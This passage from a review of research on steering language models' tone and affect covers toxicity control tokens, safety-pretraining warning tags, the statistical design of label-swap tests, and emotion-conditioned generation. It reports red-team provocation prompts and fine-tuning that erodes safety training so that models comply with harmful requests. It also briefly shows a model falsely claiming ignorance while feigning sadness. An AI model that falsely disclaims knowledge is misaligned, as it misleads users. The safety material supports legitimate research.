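- Unlikelihood training was by far the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic text, although it did badly on a reading test.
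- Conditional training reduced the variety of words in the output.

Over the provocation test's ten rounds, another language model wrote new prompts based on the ones that had worked best so far. Conditional training kept toxicity up to ten times lower than ordinary training, but every model's toxicity scores kept rising, with no sign of levelling off by the last round.

Labels worked much better when they were used from the start of training. Korbak and colleagues also trained models without labels for the first half or nine tenths of training and used labels only for the rest. These models never caught up with those that had labels from the start, and adding labels later gave worse results. This may be another reason why Xu and colleagues got a strong effect by training from scratch and a weak one by fine-tuning.

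These experiments are limited evidence about how a chatbot with an offensiveness setting would behave, because the texts weren't replies to anyone, the same classifier supplied the labels and scored the output, and the main results include no text written after the "bad" marker. Google used the idea in a commercial model, PaLM 2, released in 2023. Google added control tokens for toxicity to only a fraction of the pretraining text, and Korbak and colleagues describe the results as good, without giving figures. If a fraction is enough, developers wouldn't have to score all of their pretraining text.

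### A web address in place of a score

A label can reduce toxicity even if it isn't about toxicity. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained models on pages with the web address at the top and repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test on a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They used the same classifier and again had the model write 4,096 texts from scratch. Starting each text with en.wikipedia.org made the output several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model without an address.

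They also gave the address to the ordinary model, which had been trained without addresses systematically attached to its pages, and its toxicity fell too. A model trained on enough web text can probably predict what sort of writing follows a Wikipedia address. Toxicity fell more in the model trained with addresses, so that training accounted for part of the effect, but not all of it.

The obvious way to test the opposite setting is with boards.4chan.org, the address of a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues tried this address only on multiple-choice questions. With it, the model got 53.6% right on a test of common sense, compared with 60.9% with a trivia site's address. The choice of address therefore affects the model's answers, but it is unclear how toxic the model's writing would be with the 4chan address.

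A web address also steers the model toward the kind of writing found at that site. A map-game robot that always started from en.wikipedia.org might stop insulting the player, but it might also respond to a lost round with facts about Portugal's exports.

### A warning tag for the software to avoid

The experiments described so far try to steer the model by putting a label in its input. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) leaves the prompt unchanged and instead inserts a warning tag at random positions in training text that its classifiers scored as unsafe. The tags amount to 5% of the text's length, and safe text never contains them. A model trained on this text learns to expect the tag when a passage is turning unsafe, so the tag's probability works like a safety classifier built into the model.

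Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses that probability. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished replies, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. Before that last step, Safe Beam Search computes how likely the warning tag is to come next in each extended reply, and discards the half in which the tag is most likely.

Take four invented candidates for a reply that begins "You were", when the software has room to keep two:

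| Next word | Probability | Probability of the warning tag after it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| useless | 0.30 | 0.20 | Discarded |
| close | 0.20 | 0.01 | Kept |
| hopeless | 0.15 | 0.25 | Discarded |
| lucky | 0.10 | 0.03 | Kept |

This resembles FUDGE, except that the model itself makes the predictions. Because the tags sat at random points in the training text, the model was also trained to judge unfinished sentences. The software always discards half of the candidates, however safe or unsafe they are, so it throws away good replies in a harmless conversation and still keeps some candidates when all of them are harmful.

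Maini and colleagues measured how often versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests. After ordinary safety training, every version refused nearly all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but tends to weaken what a model learned late in training. After this, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests. Rewriting unsafe training text in an educational style and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons reduced this to 20.0%. The tags, probably together with the search that depends on them, reduced it to about 8%.

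When the researchers left the tags out of pretraining and added them only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of the requests. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding about early labels, and the model was more than ten times as large as theirs. When the researchers instead filtered the training data to keep only the safest text, the model complied with 43.8% of the requests, more than the model trained on everything, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise anything unsafe.

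The study measures compliance with requests for things like malware, not rudeness, so "You're useless at this" would count as a success in reply to a request for a computer virus. The method also has no setting for the user to change. An operator could discard more or fewer than half of the candidates, but the study doesn't test whether that would give graded control.

### Which experiments changed only the label

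| Study | Settings compared in the same model | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Safe and Unsafe; nine styles | 6.1% flagged against 74.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | Toxicity at 0, 3, 6 and 9 | Average score of 0.063 against 0.104 |
| Gao and colleagues | Wikipedia address or none | Several times less toxic than an ordinary model |
| Baheti and colleagues | Polite settings only | 22.8% offensive against 26.0% for DialoGPT |
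| Korbak and colleagues | "Good" only | 0.0011 against 0.0141 for an ordinary model |
| Maini and colleagues | No label in the input | About 8% compliance against 20.0% without tags |

Only the first two studies raised and lowered an offensiveness setting while keeping everything else fixed, and their results are very different. Part of the difference comes from the measurements, because the share of flagged replies can change sharply when an average score hardly changes. The training data probably matters more. About one in six of the Reddit replies was offensive, so Xu and colleagues' model had many examples of what "Unsafe" meant. Dong and colleagues trained their model mainly on conversations with a helpful assistant and tested it on requests for an assistant that was both excellent and toxic.

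Comparing the polite setting with an ordinary model can still give good evidence if both models learned from the same text. If the markers had no effect on Korbak and colleagues' conditional model, it would have written much like the ordinary one, so a thirteenfold difference is hard to explain unless the "good" marker works. This reasoning fails for Baheti and colleagues' comparison because their labelled model was trained on offensive replies that the developers of DialoGPT had tried to keep out of its training data.

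For a developer who only wants polite output, a working "good" setting is enough. The map-game robot needs intermediate settings, because a typical tease might belong at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale. None of these experiments shows that a model can hit a middle level as judged by human raters. Dong and colleagues' tests of intermediate settings come closest, but only a classifier scored the output. No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the test on a current model, although anyone can download Nvidia's 13-billion-parameter version of SteerLM.

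## How to test whether a stated affect changes the output

The label-swap test that Facebook's researchers ran with Safe and Unsafe also works for affect. The tester generates one batch of replies to a situation with "excited" in the input and another with "impatient", then asks people who can't see the labels how the replies sound. If the label works, the ratings should differ in the right direction, and by more than they do between two batches with the same label.

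### Setting up the test

Sixty situations would be a good start, about as many as the map game already has. Each one has to make sense in every mood without hinting at any of them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this precaution in a benchmark for sentiment, personality and wording, where a model rewrote test questions that might have prompted the target behaviour on their own.

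The test should run every situation with every label and generate about five replies for each combination, because replies vary by chance. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token each time, doesn't solve this. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that a commercial model's output can vary even then, and that a single fixed setting may not represent its usual behaviour. Each reply should come from a new conversation, and the labels should run in mixed order, so that an unannounced update to the model doesn't affect only one label.

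| Input | What it shows |
|---|---|
| "Excited", "indifferent" or "impatient" | Whether the tone follows the label |
| No label | The model's usual tone |
| A random label, such as "coastal" | Whether any extra word changes the tone |
| A reworded label, such as "short-tempered and teasing" | Whether the effect depends on one particular word |
| No label, in a second batch | How much two batches differ by chance |

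Adding a reworded version of all three moods brings the total to nine conditions and 2,700 replies. Five affect ratings for each reply would cost about $400 at the robot study's 2021 rates.

### What the controls rule out

A no-label condition shows how much of the tone the model would have used anyway. Xu, Xu and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 4 for how well they expressed a requested trait. A written instruction raised the small model Gemma 2's average score from 1.40 to 2.87 for broad sentiment targets, a gain of 1.47 points, and from 0.45 to 2.57 for broad personality targets, a gain of 2.12. The scores with the instruction would, on their own, suggest similar control over both.

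The no-label condition is less informative for a model that always had a label in training, because the model may behave oddly without one, as Gao and colleagues' models did without their web addresses. Comparing "excited" with "impatient" avoids this problem because both conditions include a label.

The random label tests whether the meaning of the word matters. If "coastal" makes the robot as curt as "impatient" does, the model is probably reacting to an unexpected word in its input. Rewording the label tests whether the result holds for only one word. Lin cites a study in which changing "Case 1" to "(A)" dramatically altered models' moral judgements, and recommends combining every real change to the input with irrelevant changes of wording or format. If rewording removes the effect in a chatbot that follows instructions, the effect depends on the specific word rather than the mood it names.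 In a model trained on fixed tags, the same result may only mean that the operator has to use the exact tag.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the comparison of two identical batches a null test. The difference should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than the label is changing the ratings, such as a new group of raters or a model update. Kaplan also found that the effects of fine-tuning could almost disappear from a model's answers when it reasoned before answering, and return when reasoning was off. The effects of affect labels might do the same, so it's worth running the test with reasoning on and off.

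A label can also change what the model infers about the situation, and none of these controls detects that. Lin describes the same problem with prices. A model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may infer that competitors' prices have risen too. Similarly, a model given the label "impatient" may infer that the player has been slow and write "You've had five minutes." Raters will correctly identify the line as impatient, even though the model invented the five minutes. Stating the elapsed time and the score in every situation makes invented facts less likely and easier to spot.

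### Hiding the label from raters

Raters need the situation to judge a reply, but they shouldn't see the requested mood. In the robot study's published example, the situation states the mood ("If the robot is excited, how would it say goodbye"), so experimenters would have to remove that clause. They should also remove any tag the model copies into its reply, using a rule they chose before seeing the results. Dialogue such as "I'm so excited!" should stay, because the player would hear it.

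Raters who see the same goodbye in three moods will quickly guess the purpose of the test. It's better to show each rater a given situation only once and give everyone a balanced mix of labels. Raters also shouldn't know which lines come from a model. Nyberg and colleagues told their raters that a robot had produced the lines, and thought this had probably influenced the typicality scores, since people may find vague or odd wording normal for a machine.

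### Two models with the same ratings

The following ratings are invented. Two models each wrote two replies for every combination of four situations and three labels. Each number is one reply's average affect rating on the robot study's scale, from −4 (frustrated) to +4 (excited).

| Situation | Model | "Excited" | "Indifferent" | "Impatient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins | A | +4, +3 | +1, 0 | −1, −2 |
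| | B | +3, −1 | +4, −2 | +1, 0 |
| The team loses | A | +2, +1 | 0, −1 | −3, −4 |
| | B | +1, −4 | 0, −1 | +2, −3 |
| The player is slow | A | +2, +2 | 0, −1 | −2, −3 |
| | B | +2, −2 | 0, −1 | +2, −3 |
| Goodbye | A | +3, +3 | +1, 0 | −1, −2 |
| | B | +3, −2 | +3, −1 | +1, 0 |

In each situation, both models received the same six ratings in a different order, so their pooled figures are identical, with an average of +0.08, a standard deviation of 2.2 and a range from −4 to +4. Each model has ten replies on the excited side, with an average strength of 2.2, and ten on the frustrated side, with an average strength of 2.0. The robot study's published averages are also pooled.

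Sorting the ratings by label separates the two models:

| | "Excited" | "Indifferent" | "Impatient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average | +2.5 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Model B, average | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

The difference between "excited" and "impatient" is 4.75 points for model A and zero for model B.

Calculating the difference separately for each situation shows how uncertain these differences are. The results are 5, 5, 4.5 and 4.5 for model A, and 0.5, −1, 0.5 and 0 for model B. The standard error is the standard deviation of a model's four differences divided by $\sqrt{4}$. With so few situations, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean, so model A's runs from about 4.3 to 5.2. Comparing labels within the same situation removes the effect of winning or losing on the tone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing two models question by question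 for the same reason.

Model B's interval runs from −1.1 to +1.1, so its label could have an effect of a whole point in either direction. Kaplan recommends stating how large an effect could exist despite a null result. If a developer decides in advance that differences under half a point don't matter, only an interval entirely between −0.5 and +0.5 would justify saying that the label has no useful effect.

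### Right mood, wrong mood

An average can hide which moods the model gets wrong. Counting ratings of +2 or more as excited, −2 or less as frustrated, and everything in between as indifferent gives a table of designated affect against perceived affect:

| Label | Model A: excited / indifferent / frustrated | Model B: excited / indifferent / frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 7 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
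| Indifferent | 0 / 8 / 0 | 2 / 5 / 1 |
| Impatient | 0 / 2 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 2 |
| All replies | 7 / 11 / 6 | 7 / 11 / 6 |

Model A gets 21 of 24 replies right, and its three mistakes are all too mild. Model B gets 10 right, compared with 8 expected by chance. The cut-off points are a choice, so they should also be fixed beforehand.

The mutual information between the label $A$ and the raters' category $R$ summarises such a table in one number:

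$$I(A;R) = \sum_{a,r} P(a,r)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,r)}{P(a)\,P(r)}$$

Here $P(a,r)$ is the share of all replies in one cell, and $P(a)$ and $P(r)$ are the shares in its row and column. Model A's table gives 1.08 bits and model B's gives 0.08, out of a possible 1.58.

Even 0.08 bits is not evidence of an effect. Random unevenness in a small table always looks like a little information, and with three labels, three categories and $N$ independent replies, the average false reading is roughly

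$$\frac{(3-1)(3-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

which is 0.12 bits for 24 replies. A direct check is to shuffle the labels within each situation a thousand times and recalculate. If many of the shuffled tables give 0.08 bits or more, the original figure means nothing.

Mutual information also doesn't show whether a reply's mood matches its label. A model that sounded frustrated whenever the label was "excited", and excited whenever it was "impatient", would score as highly as one that got both right. Because the raters reduce each reply to one of three moods, the measure also misses changes in wording that don't alter the mood they choose. It's most useful for comparing labels that don't form a scale, such as "nostalgic", "suspicious" and "proud", for which an average difference would make no sense.

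### From slightly to extremely impatient

The robot's mood was supposed to shift gradually, which three labels can't fully test. A fuller test would request several intensities, such as −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4, or "slightly impatient" and "extremely impatient". Different levels can produce nearly the same output. In a small experiment in *SENSESHIFT* (2026), adding "very" to the requested sentiment barely changed GPT-4o-mini's story endings, and the scores rarely reached either extreme.

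The rank correlation that Labroo and colleagues used shows whether the replies' ratings follow the requested order, and the slope of a line fitted to those ratings shows how much they change with the request. Suppose requests for −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 produce average ratings of −0.8, −0.4, 0, +0.4 and +0.8. The rank correlation is 1, but the slope is only 0.2, so the ratings change by a fifth of the amount requested. A well-calibrated model would have a slope near 1 and an average rating near 0 when the request is 0.

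If a model ranks the replies, the order in which it reads them affects the ranking. Labroo and colleagues first showed their judge all five texts at once, and it ranked the first one lowest far too often. They switched to comparing two texts at a time and ran every pair in both orders.

### Situations and raters as sources of variation

Five people rating five replies to one situation produce 25 numbers, but these aren't 25 independent tests of the label. Lin warns that treating them as independent makes false positives more likely. A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating the label's effect alongside the other reasons why ratings differ:

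$$y = \mu + \beta_a + S_s + (SA)_{sa} + L_i + R_r + (RA)_{ra} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the rating that rater $r$ gives to reply $i$, which the model wrote for situation $s$ with label $a$. The overall average is $\mu$, and the result of interest is $\beta_a$, the average effect of the label. The other terms account for several kinds of variation:

- $S_s$: replies to some situations sound more cheerful than others, whatever the label.
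- $(SA)_{sa}$: the label works better in some situations than in others.
- $L_i$: two replies to the same input differ by chance.
- $R_r$: some raters hear frustration everywhere.
- $(RA)_{ra}$: some raters notice a change of mood more than others do.
- $\varepsilon$: whatever remains.

Analysts call these random effects because they treat the situations and raters as samples from a larger population that the conclusion should cover. An experiment with several observations per combination needs terms like the two in brackets, as Barr (2013) explains in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*. Without them, a label that works very well in two situations and not at all in the rest can look reliably effective.

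The bracketed terms can also reveal effects that cancel out. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across many languages, reports an effect that runs in opposite directions in different models, so the pooled estimate is near zero. An "excited" label might similarly produce warmth after a win and gloating after a loss.

More situations usually help more than more replies. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the label's effect from one situation to another, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of ratings for replies to the same input. With $S$ situations and $n$ replies per label in each, the standard error of the difference between two labels is

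$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Sn}}$$

Adding replies per situation shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, which are invented but plausible values. With 300 replies per label, six situations with 50 replies each give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.1 points, while 60 situations with five replies each give ±0.4. Six situations with five replies each, as in the robot study, give ±1.7. That design could detect an effect as strong as model A's but not a modest one.

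### Separating miscalibration from side effects

Even if the label "impatient" makes the replies more impatient, it may also make them shorter, ruder or harder to understand. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure requested and unrequested changes together.

They studied models that rewrite texts. Each text becomes a point whose coordinates are its attributes, such as reading difficulty and formality, on scales from 0 to 1. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the target and $\hat z$ the text that the model writes. The steering error is the straight-line distance $\|z^* - \hat z\|$ between target and output. If $e_\parallel$ is the part of this error along the requested direction and $e_\perp$ is the part at right angles to it, then

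$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e_\parallel|}{\|z^* - z_0\|} \qquad \text{side-effect share} = \frac{\|e_\perp\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration measures the error relative to the change the user requested. The side-effect share, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, measures the unrequested change relative to the whole distance the text moved.

Suppose a text scores 0.4 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality. The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the target scores are 0.7 and 0.5. The model's version scores 0.6 and 0.7.

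1. The requested change is 0.3 in difficulty and 0 in formality.
2. The text gained 0.2 in difficulty, so it fell 0.1 short. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33.
3. It also gained 0.2 in formality, which nobody requested. It moved $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$ in total, so the side-effect share is 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.
4. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$.

A test that measured only difficulty would record two thirds of the requested change and miss the increase in formality.

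The side-effect share does not measure how far a text moved. A text that moved only from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.41, 0.51) would also have a share of 0.71, although no reader would notice the difference. A model can get a share of zero by copying the original. Readers therefore need to consider all three numbers together.

A new line of dialogue has no original text to compare it with, but the average reply generated without a label can serve as the baseline. Comparing labeled replies with this baseline on perceived affect and offensiveness would show whether the label "impatient" makes the robot sound more impatient, more offensive or both. The method detects side effects only in the attributes it measures.

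### What Chang and colleagues found

Chang and colleagues tested reading difficulty, formality, length and lexical diversity (the variety of words) rather than affect, and left goals such as style to future work. They measured all four attributes with fixed formulas so that a judge's mistakes wouldn't be attributed to the model. Their main test paired each of 64 texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, with 32 requests. Each request concerned three of the four attributes, as in "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". The words "slightly" and "much" indicated small and large changes.

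Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Its median side-effect share was 0.718, close to the 0.71 in the example above. Larger and newer models generally had less miscalibration but almost as many side effects. The newest models tested, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, were from early 2025.

Texts that are hard to read are often formal too, and the models behaved as if the two went together. Llama 3.3's median error was 0.404 for requests that followed this correlation, such as harder to read and more formal, and 0.535 for requests that opposed it, such as harder to read and less formal. A request for an "impatient but polite" robot also opposes a correlation if impatient robots tend to be rude.

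Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better, and four attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were enough to beat a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did, and Chang and colleagues tried to make them more common with reinforcement learning, using a low steering error as the reward. This was an easier test, with only difficulty and formality measured and usually just one of them requested:

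| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

On average, the training greatly reduced miscalibration but left side effects about the same. The low share of side effects before training is partly misleading because the untrained model copied the original text for 13% of the requests, which the trained model never did.

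Chang and colleagues report that training reduced the gap in side effects between requests that follow the correlation and those that oppose it from 0.114 to 0.005, which they present as better independent control. But the gap shrank mostly because the easier requests, those that follow the correlation, got worse. Their side-effect share rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the share for opposing requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

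A measured side effect can come from the scoring formula as well as the model. In one rewrite, the trained model had to make a news text less formal and changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". The reading-difficulty score rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6 because filler words made the sentences longer, and the formula gives longer sentences a higher grade. Many readers would probably find the new version easier. A test of affect could go wrong in the same way if, for example, a classifier counted every exclamation mark as excitement.

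### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Chang and colleagues' test on the leading models of late 2026, but later studies have looked for side effects in other ways. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test described here. Cho, Yuan and colleagues generated opening replies to 200 conversations, adding "Please be friendly" or the same request with one of eleven other style words to the instructions. They generated five replies per style word and one neutral reply with no style word. A judge model compared each styled reply with the neutral one on all twelve styles, with a 50% win rate meaning no effect.

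Asking for a style usually produced it, but often changed other styles too. Concise replies seemed more expert than neutral ones only 25.6% of the time. The effects weren't always symmetric. Asking for impartiality made replies seem less empathetic (40.1%), while asking for empathy made them seem slightly more impartial (57.6%). Because every styled reply in a conversation was compared with the same neutral one, an unusual neutral reply could distort the results for all twelve styles. Using several neutral replies per conversation would have prevented this.

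When a prompt for one style weakened another, asking for both had mixed results. Adding "expert" to "concise" on Llama 3 raised the win rate against neutral replies from 28% to 71% for expertise, but lowered it from 81% to 48% for conciseness. Adding "efficient" to "polite" on Qwen3 raised the win rate for politeness from 70% to 98%. Two styles that seem to conflict can therefore support each other, but testing is needed to find out which pairs do.

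The side effects also varied between models. They were strong in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but GPT-5-mini showed only weak effects of any kind in task-oriented conversations.

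## Experiments that change the affect label or instruction

Researchers have run versions of the label-swap test with emotion labels since 2017. Changing the label nearly always changed the output, but models were generally better at sounding pleased than angry or disgusted. In long conversations, a mood requested at the start often faded.

### A strength setting for emotion

Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues (2017), in *Affect-LM*, added an emotion setting to a small neural network that had learned from transcripts of 11,700 phone calls between strangers. During training, software looked up the preceding words in a psychological dictionary and recorded whether they included terms for positive emotion, negative emotion in general, anger, sadness or anxiety. To generate text, the operator chose one of these five categories by hand, along with a strength $\beta$:

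$$P(\text{next word} = i) \propto e^{\,u_i + \beta v_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is how well word $i$ fits the preceding words, and $v_i$ is how well it fits the chosen emotion. Suppose that for anger, "hate" has a $v$ of 0.8 and "chair" has a $v$ of 0. Compared with no emotion setting, a strength of 1 multiplies the probability of "hate" relative to "chair" by 2.2, and a strength of 3 multiplies it by 11. This works much like See and colleagues' weighted decoding, but uses a learned emotion score instead of word rarity.

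The researchers generated more than 200 sentences, apparently for each emotion, at several strengths, including 0, which switches the emotion off. Some sentences began with a fixed opening such as "I feel so". Two crowd workers rated each sentence on seven-point scales for the emotions and for grammar.

At higher strength settings, raters found "happy" sentences happier, "sad" ones sadder and "anxious" ones more anxious. They also found "angry" sentences angrier, but couldn't reliably tell anger from sadness and anxiety, so the anger setting probably produced general unpleasantness. The paper shows the size of these changes only in graphs. Grammar got worse as the strength rose, except in angry sentences. The drop was statistically significant only at the highest strength for positive and general negative emotion, and at the two highest for sadness and anxiety. The paper's claim to preserve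 grammar therefore holds only for moderate strengths.

The samples show the influence of the dictionary. Given the opening "Why did you", the model continued with "miss your feelings" when set to sad and "worry about fear factor" when set to anxious. Both sentences contain emotional words, but it's hard to imagine a sad or anxious person saying them.

### Six emotions and 64 emojis

In *Emotional Chatting Machine*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) moved from single sentences to replies. They used a classifier to label about 4.4 million replies from Chinese social media as happy, liking, sad, angry, disgusted or other, and trained a model to write a reply given a post and a label. The full system also had a component that chose, for each word, between a list of emotional words and the ordinary vocabulary.

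They compared it with a model that received the label but lacked the extra components, and with one that had no label at all. For 200 posts, each labelled model wrote one reply per category, while the unlabelled model supplied its six most probable replies. Three annotators judged whether each reply matched the requested emotion:

| Requested emotion | No label | Label only | Full system | Training replies |
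|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 26% | 61% | 70% | 306,000 |
| Liking | 34% | 66% | 70% | 1,227,000 |
| Sad | 8% | 23% | 31% | 537,000 |
| Angry | 5% | 16% | 22% | 235,000 |
| Disgusted | 4% | 16% | 19% | 689,000 |
| Average | 15% | 36% | 42% | |

Adding the label more than doubled the average success rate, and the other components raised it a little more, but about four in five requests for anger or disgust still failed. Angry replies also fit the post less well, averaging 0.98 out of 2 for content, compared with 1.22 for replies generated without a label.

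The researchers attribute the poor content of angry and disgusted replies to a lack of training data. That could be true of anger, but the training data contained more than twice as many disgusted replies as happy ones. A likelier cause is that the emotion in the training replies was often unclear. By the researchers' count, about 74% of the emotional replies contained only common words that left the emotion implicit or ambiguous.

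An automatic check gave much better results than the human evaluation. The classifier found the requested emotion in 77.3% of the full system's replies, compared with 17.9% for the unlabelled model. Leaving the "other" category out of the human average can't explain the gap, because even if every "other" reply had passed the automatic check, the classifier would still have accepted about 73% of the rest. The same classifier had labelled the training data, and it agreed with human labels on only 62.3% of test sentences, so the system probably learned some of the classifier's mistakes.

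Zhou and Wang (2017), in *MojiTalk*, used the emojis that people had put in about 600,000 Twitter replies as labels, rather than labels from a classifier. Every model received one of 64 emojis as input. A classifier correctly identified the emoji from the text for 33.9% of the basic model's replies and 42.1% of the best model's, but for only 32.1% of replies written by people. The best model had an unfair advantage because the same classifier had supplied the reward during its training and had picked the best of five attempts at each reply. The model may just have exaggerated the features the classifier relied on.

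However, five human judges per tweet also compared the models' replies to 100 tweets. They chose the best model's reply as the better fit for the emoji 50.0% of the time and the basic model's 19.6% of the time, with ties making up the rest. They found the two models about equally good at replying to the tweet. Both models were given the emoji, so the result shows that one used it better than the other, but not how much either model's replies would have changed without it.

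### Asking for an emotion in words

Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, compared more than 20 versions of a prompt such as "Answer the following question expressing disgust". They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, 40 factual questions and 40 that invited an opinion. They requested an answer to each question in six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), which produced 480 replies for each version of the prompt.

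A classifier assigned an emotion to each reply, and the researchers calculated an F1 score for each of the six emotions. Their Emotion Score is the average of these F1 scores, weighted by how often each emotion was requested. In this experiment, all six were requested equally often.

| Prompt | Emotion Score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.738 |
| Instruction with six examples written by a person | 0.785 |
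| Instruction with six examples written by another model | 0.605 |
| Instruction with lines from an existing emotion dataset | 0.533 |
| Instruction to explain how the reply expresses the emotion | 0.533 |
| Fine-tuning on 96 human-written examples | 0.743 |

When the prompt had no emotional instruction, the classifier labelled 55 of 80 replies neutral and 23 joyful, and none as disgust, sadness or surprise. The plain instruction therefore had a large effect. The advantage of human-written examples is less certain, because a similar set by a different person scored only 0.645. Sahler and Jentzsch also picked the best prompt using the same 80 questions they scored it on, so some of its lead may be luck.

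The score of 0.785 doesn't show which emotions scored low, because the paper gives only one overall figure per prompt. It could come from six emotions at about 0.79 each, or from five at 0.90 and one at 0.20. A developer who needs an impatient robot would want to know the score for anger.

### Expressing an emotion or naming it

When asked for the chemical formula for table salt, gpt-3.5-turbo began one of its sad replies with "I'm feeling a bit sad because I don't know", although it could give the formula. The reply stated an emotion and a false reason for it, and left the question unanswered. The fine-tuned version did the same with anger, writing "I am so angry that I can't remember it".

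The *Emotional Chatting Machine* similarly produced replies for happy and sad that were nearly the same apart from the emotion word. In response to a post that called a promise something a cheater tells a fool, it wrote "I'm just a happy fool" for happy and "I am a sad fool" for sad.

An impatient person is more likely to say "Are you still looking?" than "I am impatient". A classifier can easily give both lines the same label, so a model may score high just by adding the right adjective. Researchers could check this by deleting every word that names an emotion and having people rate what is left. None of these studies reports such a test, so their scores probably overstate how well the models expressed the emotions.

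### "You are very emotional"

A vaguer instruction can have a strong effect in an unexpected direction. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, on thousands of user messages. They left the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, empty or set it to "You are very emotional" or "You always remain calm and composed". A larger model, Qwen3-32B, classified the emotion of every reply.

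The researchers compared each reply's emotion with the user's and report two figures. Recall for sadness is the share of sad messages that got a sad reply, and precision is the share of sad replies that went to sad messages. These figures measure how often the model mirrored the user, but they also reveal how common each kind of reply was:

$$\text{sad replies} = \text{sad messages} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

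The messages were the same under every prompt, so dividing one prompt's ratio by another's gives the change in the number of sad replies. For Qwen3-4B, recall and precision were 0.564 and 0.504 with the empty prompt, and 0.949 and 0.146 with the emotional one. The ratio rose from 1.12 to 6.51, so sad replies became 5.8 times as common. The same calculation for every emotion gives the following:

| Emotion of the reply | Qwen3-4B, "emotional" | LLaMA 3.2-3B, "emotional" | Qwen3-4B, "calm" | LLaMA 3.2-3B, "calm" |
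|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 5.8 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Fear | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Joy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Surprise | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Anger | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Disgust | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A value of 1 means no change from the empty prompt. "Emotional" replaced most neutral replies with sad ones and made joy, surprise and disgust rarer. Zhang and Zhong interpret the change as sympathy, which fits a model trained to help people with their problems. "Calm" had little effect on LLaMA, probably because its replies were already calm. On Qwen it mainly removed anger and disgust, which were rare to begin with.

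The dataset mislabels some messages. In the paper's example, it labels a user's message, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", as sadness. These errors distort recall and precision but not the calculation above, which depends only on how the larger model classified the replies. That model could still have confused sympathy with sadness, a difference that would matter to a developer.

Models also differ in their default tone, so the same label can require a larger change from some than from others. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared models on tasks that included impossible number puzzles, with no affect label. Google's Gemma filled its most frustrated replies with words like "struggling", while GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical. A request for calm would therefore require a much larger change from Gemma than from GPT-5.2.

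### Degrees of feeling

The map-game robot was supposed to become gradually more impatient, which requires a scale for emotion. Psychologists often describe emotions with two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). An impatient robot has low valence and fairly high arousal, while an indifferent one has near-neutral valence and low arousal.

In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) described five levels each of valence and arousal in words, from "very negative (unpleasant)" to "very positive (pleasant)" and from "very calm" to "very excited". They gave 12 open models a character with one of these moods and collected 250 replies per model to a neutral script. They then scored the replies with a classifier and calculated the rank correlation between the requested and measured levels.

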